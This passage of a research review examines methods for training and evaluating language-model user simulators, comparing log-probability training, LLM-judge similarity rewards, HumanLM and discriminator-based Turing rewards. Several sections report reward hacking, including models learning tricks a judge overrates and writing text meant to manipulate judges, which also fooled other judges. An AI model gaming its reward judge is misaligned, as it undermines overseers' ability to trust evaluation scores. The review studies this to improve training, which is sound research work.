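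The replies from the log-probability models are short and ordinary. In one dialogue, a sick child talks to their mother, whose real reply begins "It's a rash. I'd better take you to see the doctor." The SFT model has her say "Maybe you should go to the doctor", as if the child could go alone. The model with reasoning has her promise to call the doctor and stay at home.

In another dialogue, someone's cat has run away and they still hope it will come back. The SFT model generates a question about where the cat went, which the speaker has already covered. The reasoning model generates an expression of sympathy, followed by a statement that it has a cat too and that she's very cute. Gandhi and colleagues count this as empathy, although some people who had just lost a cat might not. They picked both examples to illustrate the advantage of reasoning, so we can't tell from them how often it helps.

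### How far to trust the comparison

SFT and the latent-variable method both train models to raise the log-probability of real replies, which is one of the tests, so these models should score best on that test. Even with a flawless judge, the judge-trained models would have lost some log-probability, because rewarding similarity narrows a model's range of replies. The drop to −4.4 or −10.2 therefore comes from both this narrowing and the tricks.

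The reasoning model may also predict people better than its −10.2 suggests. If the researchers averaged the log-probability over sampled thoughts, the figure is the lower bound described earlier, which is especially low when each thought leaves only one reply likely. The −1.24 for the model trained on log-probability would also be a lower bound, so that model's lead over SFT could be larger than the table shows.

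That lead of 0.48 nats per token is surprisingly large. It makes a typical 15-token reply more than a thousand times as probable under the reasoning model as under SFT. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no such advantage for long answers. The training curve for the reasoning run starts at −2.4, although the untrained model scores −3.56 in the comparison. A different prompt or the clipping of extreme values could explain this discrepancy, and some of the lead over SFT might then have the same cause.

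#### Dialogues that appear twice

DailyDialog also has a flaw that inflates the scores of any model trained on it. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022) found in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets* that 23% of its test examples were identical to training examples, probably because several websites for English learners shared the same material. One model they trained appeared to guess a stranger's name from a greeting because it had memorized the exchange. On a standard measure of word overlap with the real reply, their model scored about 34 on the original test set and 8 after they removed the duplicates.

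Gandhi and colleagues appear to have used the uncleaned version, because their counts of 76,052 training and 7,069 validation examples match it exactly. *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* (2022) lists 177 of the 1,000 validation dialogues and 228 of the 1,000 test dialogues as duplicates of training dialogues.

Duplicates could therefore have inflated the log-probabilities of both models trained on real replies, but they probably don't explain the whole difference between the two. A model that predicted every duplicated test dialogue perfectly, and otherwise did no better than SFT's average, would score about −1.33, still below the reasoning model's −1.24. SFT saw the same duplicates, so the reasoning model had no obvious reason to benefit more.

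The human study took its 100 contexts from the validation dialogues, so perhaps 18 of them had appeared in training. If a model had memorized the real reply, the annotators would have seen two identical replies and presumably called a tie. Such ties would pull the win rate slightly towards 50%. Without them, SFT's 47.25% would be about 46.7%.

#### A small human study

Each model received 200 judgments, from two annotators on 100 replies. A tie probably counted as half a win, since 49.75% of 200 is 99.5. The standard error is about 3.5 points if the judgments are independent, and larger if the annotators tended to agree.

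The reasoning model's 49.75% is not statistically distinguishable from SFT's 47.25%, because the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, twice the difference itself. Detecting a gap this small would take around 6,300 independent judgments per model. The improvements over the untrained model, 13 points with reasoning and 11 without, are more credible, but they would be borderline if the annotators usually agreed.

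The annotators chose the more natural and appropriate reply, which the paper's abstract describes as choosing the most human-like one. But a curt or evasive reply can be very human and still lose to a considerate one. A win rate near 50% means that the model's replies were about as acceptable as the real ones, though people might still have been able to tell them apart. The real replies were also written for language learners, so "natural" is an even less certain guide to how people talk.

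None of this changes the result for the judge-trained models. They won none of 200 judgments, so their true win rate is very unlikely to exceed 3%, even if the two annotators always agreed. The untrained model won 36.5% under the same conditions, so the training removed an ability the model already had. This result doesn't depend on log-probability, and duplicates can't explain it.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that this judge reward made the model worse at imitating people. It gives weaker evidence about judges in general, because the judge was no more capable than the model it was scoring and ignored style, and because the judge-trained models started reinforcement learning as assistants, without first going through SFT on human replies.

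### Would a stronger judge have helped?

Gandhi and colleagues report that all their models' tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. This is encouraging, but the models had learned those tricks by training against Qwen. A model trained against Claude would have had hundreds of steps to find whatever Claude overrates, so researchers have to train against a stronger judge to know whether it is harder to exploit.

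In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. They used either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), both from OpenAI, to check the model's answers against a list of criteria. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three frontier models on a reference panel rejected.

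On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gains, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving. The better judge helped here, though both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion.

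Simply making the judge larger seems to help less. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-120B supplied the scores for training smaller judges and later assessed the models trained with those judges. The judges that scored without reasoning first all led to severe reward hacking, whether they had 1.7 or 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, the hacking started later and the models' scores from GPT-OSS-120B peaked higher. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the hacking.

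Judges that reasoned before scoring only seemed to solve the problem. The models trained with them also scored highly with GPT-OSS-120B, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found text written to manipulate the judge instead of answers to the questions. The same text also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, which preferred an 8-billion-parameter model to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A high score from a second, stronger judge therefore doesn't prove that a model has improved, so Gandhi and colleagues' human study is valuable despite its small size.

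#### Which flaws a model finds

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect judges and other automatic checkers, mostly for mathematics and code. They conclude that how often a checker is wrong matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger its errors. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But an error that the model can learn to trigger can ruin the training, even if it is rare at first.

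The review describes a case in which a 30-billion-parameter checker led to much better results than a 4-billion-parameter one, but finds that larger judges aren't reliably safer. Combining judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose predicting which flaw a model will exploit by multiplying how often the untrained model produces a given kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. The product, which they call exposure, is the rate at which training would reward that answer. Of the 36 main training runs on mathematics problems, 12 led to exploitation, and in all 12 the model first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The flaw whose bad answers the judge accepted most often came first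 in only six of those 12 runs.

In the same experiments, the model exploited one judge in all three runs on hard problems, even though that judge was 97.9% accurate on a fixed test. It exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one run, and never exploited a specialized judge with just half a billion parameters. The conditions were artificial, because the model hardly ever produced the bad answers by itself and Lyu and colleagues had to plant them with fine-tuning.

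In the dialogue experiment, no one needed to plant anything, because assistants already tend to write long, agreeable replies that restate what the other person said. If the small judge overrated such replies, the model was already producing them often at the first step of training. SFT on human replies would have made them rarer, which might have mattered as much as a better judge.

Lyu and colleagues also saw exploitation only on problems that the model seldom solved. When every genuine attempt in a group fails, a trick that the judge accepts scores above the rest, so training strongly reinforces it. Predicting someone's next line is probably more like these hard problems than the easy ones, because few genuine guesses will match what the person said next.

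#### When the judge is right and the reward is wrong

A strong judge can apply its criteria correctly and still reward bad replies if the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked a panel of judges to compare the original model with the one trained on medical questions using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when given the list of criteria, but preferred the original on 78% without the list. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about 1 point higher than the original's for completeness and almost 3 points lower for conciseness.

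About 90% of the weight in those criteria went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or things it should avoid. Gandhi and colleagues' completeness score has the same bias, so replacing their judge with a frontier model might have made the scores more accurate but still left the replies too long. Penalizing mistakes can instead make replies too short. In OdysSim, where a judge deducted points for each mistake, the simulated people said almost nothing.

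Mahmoud and colleagues found that log-probability can help show when a model is exploiting its judge. They had the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much the log-probability of those answers dropped when the criteria were removed. As the model learned to meet the criteria unprompted, this gap shrank. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Researchers training a simulator can use an easier check, the log-probability of held-out real replies. A fall is a good reason to read what the model is writing, though it doesn't prove that the model is exploiting the judge, because a narrower range of replies can also cause one.

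#### A similarity reward that didn't collapse

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter simulator with a similarity reward from a 397-billion-parameter judge, more than a hundred times the size of the judge in the DailyDialog experiment. People then saw a real message and a generated one and chose which the real user had written. For chats with assistants, they picked the simulator's message 50% of the time, compared with 49% after SFT alone. For Reddit comments, they picked it 52% of the time, compared with 41% after SFT alone. Training with a judge that compares content therefore left human-likeness about the same in assistant chats and improved it in Reddit comments.

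Wang and colleagues' setup differed in more than the size of the judge. They started from a model already trained with SFT on human replies, their judge deducted points for content that wasn't in the real reply, and they penalized replies whose length was too far from the real one's. In chats, a reply could be 0.6 to 1.4 times as long as the real one without a length penalty. These measures counter the habits that ruined the DailyDialog models, and a small judge might have done reasonably well with them too. The large judge could still be hacked: in preliminary runs with their other reward, for which the judge picks out the real person's reply, some generated replies scored as more human than the real ones.

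## Wording against meaning

Log-probability weights every token equally, but only a few tokens in a reply show what the person thinks. A simulator could therefore improve its log-probability by learning how someone writes while getting worse at predicting their opinions.

Suppose someone replies to a plan to close a street to cars. The reply has 20 tokens, and only one of them, "support", shows which side the person is on. With more training, the model learns the person's habits, such as writing in lower case and starting sentences with "tbh", and gains 0.1 nats on each of the other 19 tokens. That is a small gain, like a rise in probability from 0.40 to 0.44. Meanwhile, the probability of "support" falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The reply's log-probability changes by

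19 × 0.1 + ln(0.2 / 0.8) = 1.90 − 1.39 = 0.51

Perplexity falls by about 2.5%, although the model now gives most of the probability to the wrong side.

The objective doesn't require this trade, though. A model that learned the same habits and kept "support" at 0.8 would gain the full 1.90 nats. In general,

log *p*(reply) = log *p*(position) + log *p*(wording | position)

so a model with enough data and capacity gains from getting both right. The mistake in the example is also expensive. At a probability of 0.2, "support" costs 1.61 nats, probably more than any other token in the reply, so training keeps pushing its probability back up.

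This defence is weaker when data or training time is limited. A person's style shows in nearly every token they write, while their opinion of street closures may appear once, so a model can learn the style from far fewer replies. Researchers who stop training at the lowest total loss may also stop when the model is still improving on style but already getting worse on opinions.

During training, the model predicts each token of a recorded reply from the real tokens before it. Once those tokens reveal the person's position, the model no longer has to infer it, so only the few tokens up to that point train it to do so. When the model writes its own reply, a mistake about the position affects everything that follows.

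The defence also fails if nothing in the context indicates the person's position. The model can then learn only how common each position is, so its reply will often take a different position from the real one.

### How much of the log-probability is about the choice?

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, measured something similar on multiple-choice questions. They split the negative log-probability of the correct answer, in bits, into three parts: giving one of the listed options, choosing the right one, and wording it. Accuracy depends only on the choice. Across 49 models with different tokenizers, giving a listed option accounted for more of the difference in the total than choosing the right one did, in all 16 combinations of benchmark, scoring method and model collection. The result shows that models can differ a lot in log-probability and very little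 in the choices they make, but because these were exam questions, it doesn't show how often simulators improve in wording alone.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no score can both be strictly proper for exact replies and ignore wording. Suppose two models are asked when the library shuts, and 60% of each model's replies mean "I don't know". One model always words this as "No idea, sorry", and the other words it as "Sorry, no idea" half the time. A score that ignores wording must rate the two models equally. But if people reply like the second model, a strictly proper score must rate the second model higher.

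A score can ignore wording and still be strictly proper for positions. A researcher could sample many replies from a simulator, label the position in each, and take the logarithm of the share that match the person's real position. Unlike a similarity reward, this score would not reward a simulator for always taking the most common side.

Positions are sometimes hard to label separately from style. A sarcastic "what a promising start" expresses disagreement entirely through tone. *Back in Style* (2026) takes the sociolinguistic view that a persona consists of a person's recurring stylistic choices and the stances they take. Hedging, for instance, is a habit of speech that also shows how strongly someone holds an opinion.

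### A case where likelihood training improved opinions

In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had 2,788 people discuss controversial topics in groups of four. Participants wrote short public posts and chatted with each of the others in turn. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the participants' messages and simulated the discussions. Another language model rated each post on a six-point scale from "certainly disagree" to "certainly agree".

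The average distance between simulated and real positions fell from 1.59 points to 1.14 in groups kept out of training, and from 1.64 to 1.10 on topics kept out of training. Two other models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, also improved on both tests. The researchers used test conversations to decide when to stop training, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

So likelihood training doesn't always produce a simulator that matches people's style but not their opinions. But the task here was easier than it could have been, because the prompt included the person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and their first post. A simulator that has to infer an opinion from someone's comments on other subjects has much less information. This one mostly had to learn that people seldom change their minds much. In one discussion, the model without fine-tuning played someone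 who distrusted the news media and had them end up certain that news organizations report well on the government. The fine-tuned model kept the person's distrust, as the real participant did.

### HumanLM

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) address this harder problem in *HUMANLM*. They argue that a model trained to imitate replies learns surface habits, such as frequent emoji use, but misses the beliefs and feelings behind the replies. Their simulator, HumanLM, learns both to describe a person's state of mind along six dimensions and to write the reply. The examples here are for someone replying to the street plan.

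| Dimension | What the simulator describes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | How people or the world generally work | Drivers find another route when a road closes |
| Goal | What the person wants the reply to achieve | Persuade neighbours to back the plan |
| Value | What should matter most | Children's safety |
| Stance | Agreement or disagreement with a named target | Strongly supports the closure |
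| Emotion | A feeling, its strength and its target | Mild irritation at the council's delays |
| Communication | Tone and how the person organizes the message | Blunt, with little explanation |

During training, the program picks a dimension at random, and the simulator writes four descriptions of the person's state on it. A judge, GPT-5-mini, scores each description from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the real reply. GRPO then makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely. The simulator also writes whole replies in training, which the judge scores on how well they capture the real reply's main points. At test time, the simulator writes some reasoning and then the reply.

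Wu and colleagues score the states separately because a single score for a reply doesn't show which part of it was right. A reply with the right stance and the wrong emotion might get the same 0.5 as one with the wrong stance and the right emotion. The judge sees all four descriptions together because, when it scored them one at a time, a vague description could get the same top mark as a precise one.

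#### The benchmark

To test simulators, Wu and colleagues built Humanual, which contains 216,000 responses from 26,000 users in six datasets: YouTube comments on news videos, Amazon book reviews, Reddit comments on personal conflicts, comments on political blogs, WildChat messages, and emails from the energy company Enron. In every dataset except WildChat, the simulator gets a profile of the person, which a language model wrote from up to 20 of their earlier responses.

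A judge extracts one to three main points from the real reply and averages how well the generated reply covers them. It then subtracts a penalty if the generated reply contains unsupported or conflicting content or is much too long. A reply that captures one of two points perfectly but adds a fair amount of speculation might score 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Scores are therefore low even for the best models. The table gives averages over the six datasets, out of 100.

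| Model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8b, untrained | 9.5 |
| SFT | 6.5 |
| SFT with thoughts written by GPT-5-mini | 8.6 |
| GRPO, rewarding replies only | 10.3 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

All the trained models started from Qwen3-8b. SFT made the model worse, rewarding replies improved it a little, and adding the six kinds of state improved it more. Wu and colleagues report that the SFT model imitated users' tone well, but its replies were too long and often expressed the opposite opinion to the real replies.

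#### Did SFT trade opinions for tone?

The paper's scores for individual dimensions don't fit this account very well. If SFT had learned tone in place of opinion, its stance scores should have fallen while its communication scores stayed the same or rose.

| Dataset | Stance, untrained | Stance, SFT | Communication, untrained | Communication, SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 10.3 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
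| Books | 34.1 | 25.6 | 16.6 | 9.9 |
| Personal conflicts | 38.8 | 22.7 | 16.2 | 7.9 |
| Politics | 20.4 | 11.3 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| WildChat | 4.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| Email | 27.5 | 28.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |

On the four datasets where stance got worse, communication got worse by a larger proportion. These scores look more like a general decline than a trade of meaning for wording. But "communication" covers things like directness rather than spelling or emojis, so the SFT model may still have picked up those surface habits.

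As with replies A, B and C, a simulator that matches people will contradict the real reply more often than one that always gives the likeliest answer. If someone with a given profile has a 70% chance of siding with a Reddit poster, the first simulator will contradict the real reply 42% of the time and the second 30%. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which would lower the 42% to about 34% if a single token determined which side the reply took. This effect can therefore explain only part of the SFT model's poor score.

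The long replies are harder to explain, because likelihood training should teach a model how long people's replies are. OdysSim's likelihood-trained model wrote slightly shorter replies than people. A fault in this SFT run or in the sampling may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues also found that likelihood training lowered OdysSim's scores on four of the six Humanual tasks.

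#### Is HumanLM better, or better at pleasing judges?

HumanLM was trained on scores from GPT-5-mini and got the highest scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 in testing. Both judges scored how well a reply matched the content of the real one, a measure SFT was never trained on. Using a different judge for testing also doesn't rule out reward hacking, since in Liu and colleagues' experiments, text that manipulated one judge worked on others too.

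Wu and colleagues also had a third judge, Gemini 3 Pro, rank the models on the politics dataset, and it gave the same order. When they compared embeddings of the generated and real replies, HumanLM averaged 45.7, against 42.5 for the untrained model with reasoning. This measure needs no judge, but it still compares content, so a simulator with the right range of opinions could score poorly on it. Results from Wang and colleagues independently support the narrower claim that such rewards improve content. Their similarity baseline, adapted from HumanLM, matched real replies better than the SFT model it started from.

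The best evidence for HumanLM comes from a study with 111 people. Each wrote a reply to a Reddit post about a personal conflict, then rated how similar three simulated replies were to their own. HumanLM's reply was the most similar for 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model with reasoning and 27.9% for a model trained with GRPO on replies only. Random choice would give each model about 33%. HumanLM's similarity ratings were significantly higher than the other two models'.

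Win rates are the safest figures to use from this study. The paper gives two different figures for the share of participants who found HumanLM's reply very similar to their own, 55.9% in one place and 68.6% in another.

People found the replies of the model trained on replies alone no closer to their own than the untrained model's, even though the judge had scored the trained model higher on the same kind of post (23.8 against 20.4). HumanLM improved with both the judge and people, which suggests that the separate state scores were useful.

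The study may have favoured HumanLM. Before rating the replies, participants described their own reply's stance, emotion, belief, value, goal and communication style, which may have led them to give these qualities more weight. The study also had no SFT model, so it can't show that people prefer HumanLM to a simulator trained on likelihood.

### What users think but don't write

HumanLM's judge can score a state of mind only if it shows in the real reply. For example, someone who finds an assistant's answer incomplete may rephrase the request without showing how dissatisfied they are.

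Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, train simulators to evaluate the assistant's last answer before writing the user's next message. Each evaluation contains a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a judgment of whether the assistant followed the instructions, the type of reaction (criticism, praise or neither) and a few words of feedback. They apply ordinary likelihood training to the evaluation and the real message together. This puts the missing meaning into the text the model learns to predict, without using a judge's score as a reward.

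WildChat doesn't record what users thought, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 238,636 evaluations after reading each conversation, including the user's next message. These are informed guesses, unlike the notes in ThoughtTrace, which people wrote about their own messages. The next message clearly influenced Gemini's evaluations. When Gemini acted as a simulator and rated the assistant without seeing that message, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.49 with those it had given after reading it.

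A better test uses SimulatorArena, a collection of 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on maths problems or documents and then rated it. The researchers averaged each simulator's ratings within each conversation, then calculated the rank correlation between those averages and the people's ratings.

| Gemma 3 model | Prompted to act as a user | Trained with evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
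| 4B | 0.244 | 0.384 |
| 12B | 0.295 | 0.401 |
| 27B | 0.343 | 0.383 |

The trained simulators did better at every size, but the difference at 27B could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may come from copying Gemini, a much stronger model, rather than from learning about users. Naous and colleagues don't report how well Gemini's ratings match people's on these conversations. A correlation of about 0.4 is too weak to show whether a particular user was satisfied, but it may be good enough for comparing assistants over many conversations.

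The researchers also used the simulator's ratings to train a small assistant. Its answers met 28.8% of the requirements on a benchmark's checklists before training and 41.4% after. Training with the same simulator and a separate judge gave about the same result (41.1%) but took more than twice as much computation.

#### Better wording, worse timing

The same experiments provide a real example of the difference between predicting people's wording and reproducing their behaviour. Naous and colleagues measured how well each simulator predicted the words of real messages, and whether it criticized the assistant where real users had. The table gives the results for the 12B model.

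| What the simulator writes before its message | Timing of criticism (F1) | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (SFT) | 74.4 | 3.33 |
| Only a rating | 76.4 | 3.63 |
| The full evaluation | 73.0 | 3.13 |

The simulator that wrote only a rating was the best at timing its criticism and the worst at predicting the words, and the reverse was true of the simulator that wrote full evaluations. The differences in F1 are small, and Gemini decided what counted as criticism. However, SFT also had better timing and worse perplexity than the full-evaluation simulator at 4B and 27B.

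Part of the perplexity gap may come from the lower bound discussed earlier. If the simulator samples a rating of 2 for a user who was happy with the answer, the user's real message becomes less probable. This effect is probably strongest when the simulator writes only a rating. Still, a researcher who wanted a simulator to complain at realistic moments would choose the wrong version if they looked only at perplexity.

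### Comparing perplexities across tokenizers

Even as a measure of wording, perplexity is hard to compare between models that split text differently. Suppose two models give a reply the same log-probability, −12, but one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 10. Their perplexities are 2.7 and 3.3, so the second model looks worse even though it predicts the reply equally well.

Zhou and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they list perplexities on conversation of 7.62 for OdysSim's 8B model, which uses Qwen's tokenizer, and 11.62 for UserLM-8b, which uses Llama's. If the two models predicted the text equally well, Qwen's tokenizer would have to produce about 21% more tokens from it than Llama's. That would be a big difference between two modern tokenizers, so OdysSim's lead on this test is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

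To compare models that use different tokenizers, researchers often divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which gives bits per byte. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenizer design, considers this measure directly comparable because the number of bytes depends only on the text. Schaeffer and Koyejo disagree, and show that some tokenizers give a model an advantage before training.

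An untrained model gives roughly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary. With *V* tokens in the vocabulary, it scores

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ *V*

A larger vocabulary makes each token harder to predict but splits the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects don't cancel. With a standard type of tokenizer, the score on English web text is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Tokenization helps even a model that picks tokens at random, because the usual methods turn common strings into single tokens, which makes common text more likely.

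Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that the problem affects every measure that gives equal scores to equal predictions and its best score only to the true distribution. The head start hardly matters for choosing a simulator, because a researcher wants good predictions whether they come from the model or its tokenizer. It matters more for claims about how much a model has learned about people.

### The unknown floor

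Perplexity also can't measure how close a simulator is to matching people, because the lowest possible loss is the entropy of human replies, which is unknown. UserLM-8b's perplexity of 4.33 on WildChat corresponds to a loss of 1.47 nats per token. That is 0.08 nats above the minimum if the best possible perplexity is 4, but 0.77 nats above it if the best possible is 2.

Models can still be compared on the same text with the same context and tokenizer, because the entropy is the same for each and cancels out. Entropy can differ between datasets, though, so UserLM-8b's higher perplexity on PRISM, 7.42, may mean that it models those users less well or only that they are less predictable. Giving the model more information about the speaker can also lower the entropy, so a simulator with a detailed profile could have a lower perplexity than one without and still be further from the lowest it could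 achieve.

A good model's loss on a large sample gives an approximate upper limit for the floor, since no model can do better than the floor on average. Estimating the floor directly would take many replies to the same context, and impractically many if the replies were longer than a few words, because people rarely repeat each other exactly. It would be easier to estimate how predictable people's opinions are. If a hundred people with similar profiles replied to the same post, researchers could count how many took each side.

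Judge scores have a similar problem because we don't know what score a perfect simulator would get. HumanLM's 13.2 out of 100 looks very poor, but Wu and colleagues note that people may not reproduce their own replies exactly. Researchers could estimate the score of a perfect simulator by asking participants to answer the same post again a few weeks later and having the judge compare the two answers.

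## Rewards for being indistinguishable from a real person

At any point in a conversation a person could say many things, but the recording contains only one of them. Wang and colleagues argue that a simulator should therefore earn a reward for any reply that could pass as that person's, even if it differs from the recorded one. They borrow the standard from the Turing test, which a machine passes if an evaluator can't tell its replies from a human's.

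The argument works against similarity rewards, which favour a simulator that always gives the safest reply. It is weaker against log-probability, because a simulator already scores best on that measure when it gives each reply the same probability that people do.

The objection is still partly right, because likelihood training barely penalizes the occasional nonsense words that can spoil a model's replies. A reward for indistinguishability is applied to the model's own replies, and a reply can lose most of its reward because of a single nonsense word.

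### The best possible discriminator

The mathematics comes from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which trains two models against each other. A generator produces examples, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Researchers call such a pair a GAN.

Suppose a discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated replies, and outputs the probability D(*y*) that reply *y* is real. It trains on the log-probability of the correct label, so for each reply it maximizes

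P(*y*) log D(*y*) + Q(*y*) log(1 − D(*y*))

where P is again the human distribution and Q the simulator's. Setting the derivative with respect to D(*y*) to zero gives

D(*y*) = P(*y*) / (P(*y*) + Q(*y*))

The best discriminator therefore outputs 0.5 for any reply that the simulator gives exactly as often as people do. In the running example, people say A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a simulator always says A, the best discriminator gives A a 0.33 probability of being real, and gives B and C a probability of 1. A is a normal reply, but the simulator gives it too often. The discriminator labels 75% of replies correctly by calling every A generated and every other reply real.

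Putting the best discriminator back into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q. This divergence compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

It is zero only when P equals Q, and *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives its upper limit as log 2, or 0.69 nats. A generator that perfectly fooled the best discriminator would therefore have the human distribution, which is also the optimum of likelihood training. In theory the two methods have the same goal and differ in how they penalize a model that falls short of it. The two flawed simulators from the earlier discussion of KL divergence show the difference:

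| Simulator | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always says A | infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Half nonsense, half like people | 0.69 | infinite | 0.22 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence penalizes missing replies and invented replies equally here, and neither penalty is infinite.

This result depends on retraining the discriminator as the simulator changes. If the simulator nearly always produces A, the best discriminator gives B and C the highest scores, so training shifts the simulator towards them. If the discriminator then stayed the same, the simulator would stop producing A altogether. Retraining the discriminator lowers the score of any reply that has become too common, and training can stabilise only when every reply scores 0.5.

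### How a narrow range of replies can pass

The proof also assumes a discriminator that can represent any function and has unlimited data. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) shows that without those assumptions, training can appear successful while the generated distribution is still far from the real one. The objective can come close to its best value even when the generator produces only a small range of outputs.

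Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested for this problem using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday, because there are only 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, frequent duplicates in a small sample show that a generator has few different outputs. By this test, several well-known GANs had learned a fairly narrow range. A bigger discriminator may not solve the problem. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (2022) argues that a generator can do well against every discriminator of feasible size without learning the distribution.

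A simulator could memorize a few thousand human replies and always use whichever fits best. Each reply would look human because a human wrote it. To detect the simulator, the discriminator would have to track which replies recur.

Conversation probably makes this harder, since most contexts occur only once in the data. To give A the correct score of 0.33, the discriminator has to learn that people in this position say A only half the time, which is also what the simulator has to learn. A prompted judge has even less information, because it is given one generated reply and not how often the simulator produces that reply.

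### An early attempt in dialogue

*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to conversation. Dialogue systems of the time were trained on likelihood and tended to produce dull replies such as "I don't know". The researchers first trained a small model on film subtitles in the usual way. They then rewarded it with the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human had written its reply, and kept updating the discriminator.

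Training with this reward alone made the model's perplexity rise sharply within a few hours. Li and colleagues explain that if the model happens to get worse, the discriminator soon identifies all its replies as machine-written. The rewards then indicate that the replies are bad, but not what a good one would look like, and random sampling almost never produces one. They solved the problem by alternating the adversarial updates with ordinary likelihood updates on human replies.

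According to Gul and colleagues, researchers largely abandoned this kind of training once large language models arrived. The projects that revived it in 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in whether they retrain the discriminator.

### Turing-RL

Wang and colleagues' method, Turing-RL (June 2026), uses a fixed, prompted judge. They first apply SFT to the assistant model Qwen3-8B, using real replies from PRISM chats and Reddit threads. Before each reply, they insert short reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote after seeing the reply. They then train the model with GRPO on conversations from other users, with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B as the judge.

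The judge reads the person's earlier messages, the current conversation, and the real and generated replies in random order. It scores each reply from 0 to 1 on whether it responds to the right point, whether its purpose suits the person, and whether its style and length match theirs. It then subtracts penalties for faults such as copying old messages or sounding like an assistant. The difference between the two totals determines a rating *s* from 1 (the real reply is definitely the human one) to 7 (the generated reply is), with 4 meaning that the judge can't tell. The reward is

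(min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

so a 4 earns 0.5, and anything from 5 to 7 earns 0.67. The cap is there because a reply that seems much more human than a real one is probably exploiting the judge. But a 5 still earns more than a 4, so the simulator gains from seeming slightly more human than the person.

In one example, a user asked where rain comes from, and the assistant explained and offered to say more about the water cycle. The real user then wrote "is it safe to drink the rain", while the simulator wrote "What is the water cycle?" The judge considered the simulator's question a perfectly logical response to the offer but gave it a 3 because this user normally types in lower case and leaves out question marks.

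#### A fixed judge can favour the most typical reply

The judge in this example preferred the reply that was more typical of the user. Suppose a judge always does this, giving a rating of 5 if the simulator's reply is more typical than the real one, 4 if the two are the same, and 3 if the simulator's is less typical. If A is the most typical reply and C the least, a simulator that always outputs A gets an average reward of 0.58, while one that imitates the person perfectly gets 0.50.

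So a Turing reward from a fixed judge can have the same best strategy as the similarity reward it is meant to replace. The KL penalty towards the SFT model wouldn't do much to prevent this, because Wang and colleagues set its coefficient β to 0.001, as Gandhi and colleagues did. A real judge won't be this consistent, and three passes through a small dataset may not move the simulator far towards that strategy, but the results should be read with this possibility in mind.

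#### What people thought

In the human study mentioned earlier, 360 participants read a user's history and then chose between the real reply and a generated one. For each model and dataset, six people judged each of 100 pairs. The table shows how often they chose the simulator's reply over the real one.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
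| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The Turing reward did best on chat and about as well as the similarity reward on Reddit. Its advantage on chat had *p*-values of 0.044 against SFT and 0.022 against the similarity reward. Wang and colleagues made four such comparisons, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require a *p*-value below 0.0125. Only the Reddit improvement over SFT, at 0.0095, would meet that threshold.

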